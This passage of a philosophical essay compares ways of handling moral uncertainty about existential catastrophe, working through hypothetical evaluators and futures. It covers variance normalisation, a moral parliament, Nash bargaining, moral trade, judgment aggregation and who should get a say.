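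MacAskill and colleagues show that equal ranges can also give some theories too much influence. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is forcing ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% in a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the worst outcome is equally bad on both theories, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Even at 1% credence, that outweighs saving her family, so she must tell the truth.

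MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread around their average. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision, and the further its scores are from being equal, the more influence it has. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures this distance. Rescaling each theory's scores until the variances match therefore gives equally likely theories equal influence. They recommend this only when there is no fact about how two theories compare. If there is such a fact, and one theory implies that little is at stake, the scale should reflect that.

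It might be better to find something that counts equally in both theories and use it as the common unit. This works quite well for the total view and a person-affecting view, since both count the happiness of people who already exist. It is harder for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years of life. A utilitarian counts this as 9, whatever her age. A prioritarian who takes the square root of her lifespan counts it as 1 if she is 16, because the square root rises from 4 to 5, but as only about 0.54 if she is 64. One prioritarian point is therefore worth 9 utilitarian points in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

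We face the same difficulty with the evaluators. If we assume they agree on how good a stable Earth is, we have to multiply Evaluator 1's figures by nine, because Evaluator 1 gives it 10 points and Evaluator 2 gives it 90. If we assume they agree on how good expansion into space is, we get the 0-to-1 scale again. The table shows how much credence a person needs in Evaluator 1's values before confinement comes out as bad in the sum.

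| How the scales line up | Verdict on confinement at 10% credence | Credence needed to count it as bad |
|---|---|---|
| A stable Earth is equally good on both | Bad | 0.5% |
| The original figures | Bad | 4.5% |
| Equal variance across the four futures | Good | 31% |
| Equal range across the four futures | Good | 32% |
| Equal range across the two options, confinement or none | Good | 50% |

The scale also affects whether confinement is an existential catastrophe, which depends on how much combined expected value it destroys compared with extinction. With the original figures, confinement destroys about 17% as much as extinction would, far below a catastrophe threshold α of 50%. If a stable Earth is equally good on both theories, confinement destroys about 74% as much, which is above the threshold.

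### What happens when the future is very large

In the example, space is worth at most a thousand points. With Bostrom's estimates, the imbalance between theories is far greater. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), prove that as the number of lives at stake grows, expected value increasingly favours the option that the total view prefers, however little credence a person has in that view. (More exactly, it may favour a close relative of the total view, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some fixed level.)

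One of their cases is a choice that would make present people slightly better off but add a small risk of extinction. Suppose it would give each of eight billion people the equivalent of one more good year, at a one-in-a-million risk of there being no later generations. On a view that counts only people who already exist, this is a gain of eight billion years. The total view counts the same gain but subtracts a millionth of the years of life that later generations would have. In Bostrom's Earth-bound case, they would have 10¹⁸ years, so the loss is a trillion years. With 99% credence in the first view and 1% in the total view, the expected gain is 8 billion years and the expected loss is 10 billion, so the choice is wrong. With Bostrom's lower bound of 10³⁴ years, a credence of one in a billion billion in the total view would be enough to make the choice wrong.

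Greaves and Ord's result holds for any way of comparing the theories that doesn't change with the size of the population. The 0-to-1 scale does change. A larger future makes the total view's best outcome better, which shrinks everything else on that view's scale and keeps the total view from dominating the combined verdict.

Someone who distrusts the total view may take this result as a reason to reject using expected value to handle moral uncertainty. Greaves and Ord favour that approach but have some sympathy with this reaction. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views can also dominate, because their stakes grow without limit too. Suppose a person has 0.9% credence in the total view and 0.1% in a suffering-focused view on which a vast future is ten times as bad as it is good on the total view. The two contribute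 +0.9 and −1.0 to the expected value, so this person should hope that the future doesn't happen, even if the other 99% of their credence is in views on which little is at stake.

Infinite stakes are an even worse problem. If lying is infinitely wrong under some theory, any credence in that theory outweighs all finite considerations. The strictest suffering-focused view would have the same effect if we treated torment as infinitely bad. But a person should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which the same option is infinitely good. The sum of an infinite gain and an infinite loss is undefined, so the method then recommends nothing. MacAskill and colleagues reply that infinite heavens and hells cause the same trouble for ordinary decisions under uncertainty, and admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They also suggest that such moral theories might only rank options,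 without specifying how much worse one is than another. The rankings could count towards the decision without using infinite numbers.

Some disagreements about large populations may disappear without any weighting. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if enough people exist whom our choices can't affect, the average view and several others rank options almost as theories that simply add up value do. A new person then barely changes the average, by an amount that depends on how far their welfare is above or below it. They argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter.

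### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different way of thinking about moral uncertainty, which he called a metaphor. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Newberry and Ord have since filled in some of the rules. In their version, the delegates believe that a lottery will choose among the options, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain, since a small group might win. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on an unlikely lottery result. The delegates can keep believing in the lottery because they are imaginary, whereas real politicians would soon notice that it never takes place.

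In the confinement case, Evaluator 1 has ten delegates and Evaluator 2 has ninety. If the delegates don't reach a deal, they expect a 90% chance of confinement and a 10% chance that things will continue as before. That prospect is worth about 39.5 to Evaluator 1 and 88.6 to Evaluator 2. Suppose somebody proposes a large settlement in space, with strong protections for Earth, which would be worth 500 to Evaluator 1 and 89 to Evaluator 2. Both groups of delegates prefer this to having no deal, so they should vote for it.

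This calculation never compares one evaluator's points with the other's. A theory also gets no extra delegates for implying that everything is at stake, although its delegates can concede minor questions in return for support on the ones they care about most. Extreme views therefore have some influence but cannot dominate the verdict as they can in a weighted sum.

The drawback is that the parliament's choices can go round in a circle. Suppose each of the following rankings has a third of the delegates:

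- confinement to Earth, then human expansion, then a handover to machines
- human expansion, then a handover to machines, then confinement to Earth
- a handover to machines, then confinement to Earth, then human expansion

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer confinement to expansion, two-thirds prefer expansion to a handover, and two-thirds prefer a handover to confinement. If the parliament considers two options at a time, the result depends on which pair it considers first. It could avoid this by deciding everything at once, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would choose. Newberry and Ord think circular preferences like these are almost unavoidable if extreme views are to be restrained. They cite Beckstead's argument that any way of handling uncertainty lets tiny chances of huge gains dominate, is too timid about pursuing large gains, or gives circular rankings.

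### Bargaining between theories

The parliament leaves open which deal the delegates will reach. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) replaces the voting with a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. For each possible deal, we work out how much each theory gains compared with having no deal. We then raise each gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory, multiply the results, and choose the deal with the largest product.

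Suppose a smaller settlement in space would be worth 200 to Evaluator 1 and 89.5 to Evaluator 2. If having no deal means the lottery, the products are

Large settlement: (500 − 39.5)^0.1 × (89 − 88.6)^0.9 ≈ 0.81

Small settlement: (200 − 39.5)^0.1 × (89.5 − 88.6)^0.9 ≈ 1.51

The bargainers choose the small settlement. Every weighted sum in the table is higher for the large one, because Evaluator 1 gains much more from it than Evaluator 2 loses. Multiplying all of Evaluator 1's figures by a thousand would multiply both products by a thousand, so the bargainers would still choose the small settlement. This removes the problem of scale, but the result now depends on what happens without a deal. If the majority could simply impose confinement, which is worth 90 to Evaluator 2, neither settlement would be an improvement for Evaluator 2, and Evaluator 1 would get nothing.

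Bargaining also doesn't help much when there are only two options, because there is nothing to trade. A theory on which one option is disastrous then has no more influence than a theory on which the choice barely matters. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought that bargaining was somewhat less prone to domination by extreme views, but tentatively concluded that maximising expected choiceworthiness was better overall. The published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) calls it an open question whether bargaining is better than a version of expected choiceworthiness that rescales the theories.

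Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a variant in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources proportional to their credence in it, and the theories then bargain from that starting point as if they were agents. A donor with $1,000 would start by giving $100 to Evaluator 1's causes and $900 to Evaluator 2's. This works well for money, but not for an all-or-nothing outcome such as whether humanity is confined to Earth.

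### Trade between people

Two people who disagree don't need a formula if they can find an exchange that both prefer. Ord, in *Moral Trade* (2015), compares this to children who swap packed lunches. In an example from an online entry, also called *Moral trade*, Greg strongly wants Paul to stop eating meat, and Paul strongly wants Greg to give more to the poor. So Paul becomes a vegetarian, Greg gives 1% of his income to charity, and each thinks the world is better for it.

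The two evaluators could do the same. Evaluator 1 might support stronger safeguards against dictatorship if Evaluator 2 stopped opposing settlement in space. Suppose this agreement lowered the probability of dictatorship from 0.2 to 0.1, and raised the probability of expansion from 0.3 to 0.35 and of a stable Earth from 0.5 to 0.55. Expected value would rise from 305.2 to 355.6 for Evaluator 1 and from 76 to 85 for Evaluator 2. Both would favor the agreement, even though they would still disagree about whether confinement was a catastrophe.

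People with extreme views can do well from trade, because they will give up nearly everything else for the one thing they care about. Someone with the strictest suffering-focused view would trade almost anything to prevent the agony in outcome E, the vast happy civilisation with a suffering minority, and people with the total view would have little reason to object. But nobody has to accept a bad offer, so people with extreme views can't impose them on everyone else. Trade also favours people who already have something to offer. A small people without money or votes may be unable to save its language through trade, even if it cares about that language more than anyone else does.

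### When a group votes on the reasons

Where trade fails, a group might vote. Suppose a three-member panel has to decide whether the end of economic growth has been an existential catastrophe. All three agree that it has been one if and only if growth has permanently ended and its permanent end destroys most of the future's value. Ben thinks growth has permanently ended but that people can live just as well without it. Cleo thinks a permanent end would be terrible but expects growth to resume.

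| | Growth has permanently ended | Its permanent end destroys most value | A catastrophe has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member is consistent, the panel votes by majority to accept both reasons for saying that a catastrophe has occurred and to reject the conclusion that follows from them.

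*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent results on connected questions like these if it has to work for any consistent opinions people might hold, give everyone equal weight, and decide each claim in the same way, using only people's opinions on that claim.

Groups do get around the problem in ways that List and Pettit discuss, but each way gives up one of these conditions. The panel would find that a catastrophe has occurred if it voted only on the two reasons and drew the conclusion from them, but that none has if it voted only on the conclusion. Whoever chooses which questions go to a vote can therefore choose the verdict without changing anybody's mind.

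Voting on the reasons fits Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate the science from the ethics. Experts could decide whether growth had ended, and citizens' assemblies could decide how much it mattered. But the panel would then announce a catastrophe that two of its three members deny. A vote on the conclusion avoids this, but leaves the panel without agreed reasons. Ben and Cleo both voted no, yet Cleo would want urgent action if growth failed to resume, and Ben would not. The members could instead give probabilities and values, which would show how strongly each holds each opinion. But they would need a common scale to combine the values, and the earlier problem would return.

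### Who gets a say

Some people hope to avoid such choices by having an AI act on the combined ethical views of society, as in Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what humanity would want. Seth Baum (2020) argues that this is a weak basis for ethics because society has no single combined view. Somebody has to decide whose views to include, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

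Having a say is different from having one's welfare count. A baby has no vote, but almost everyone thinks its pain matters. A person can give great weight to animals and future generations while thinking that only living adults should vote. But if most voters care little about those without a vote, the result will give them little weight, so people who want to protect them have a reason to ask for some kind of representation for them.

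Future people are difficult to represent because the decision affects who they will be. If humanity stays on Earth, Bostrom's figures imply about 10¹⁶ future people. If it expands, there could be 10³² or more. Each group might approve of the choice that produced it, and either would outnumber the eight billion people alive today. A vote that included future people would then favor whichever choice was assumed when counting them. A trustee could speak for them instead, but would have to decide which future people to represent.

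Animals can't state a view about the long-term future, so their representatives would have to infer one from how the animals live. If every animal that can suffer had an equal vote, humans would be a tiny minority, and representatives of farmed animals might vote for outcome A, the early painless extinction. Weighting the votes by each species' capacity for welfare would reduce this effect. But the weights would have to come from a theory of the Good, and people wanted a voting rule because they couldn't agree on such a theory.

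A vote may also be easy to rig. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could change the result by changing who belongs to society, for example through fertility policy or genocide. In outcome C, the permanent dictatorship, a regime that raises contented subjects would win any later vote on whether its takeover was a catastrophe. In outcome D, only the machines would be left to judge whether replacing humanity was a loss.

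Excluding machines would avoid that result, but would deny a say to beings as intelligent and sentient as the machines in D. Including them on equal terms would let anyone with enough computers outvote humanity by making eight billion copies of a machine that shared their opinions. Giving each group of copies a single vote would prevent this, but after centuries of separate lives, machines that began as copies might disagree as much as people do.
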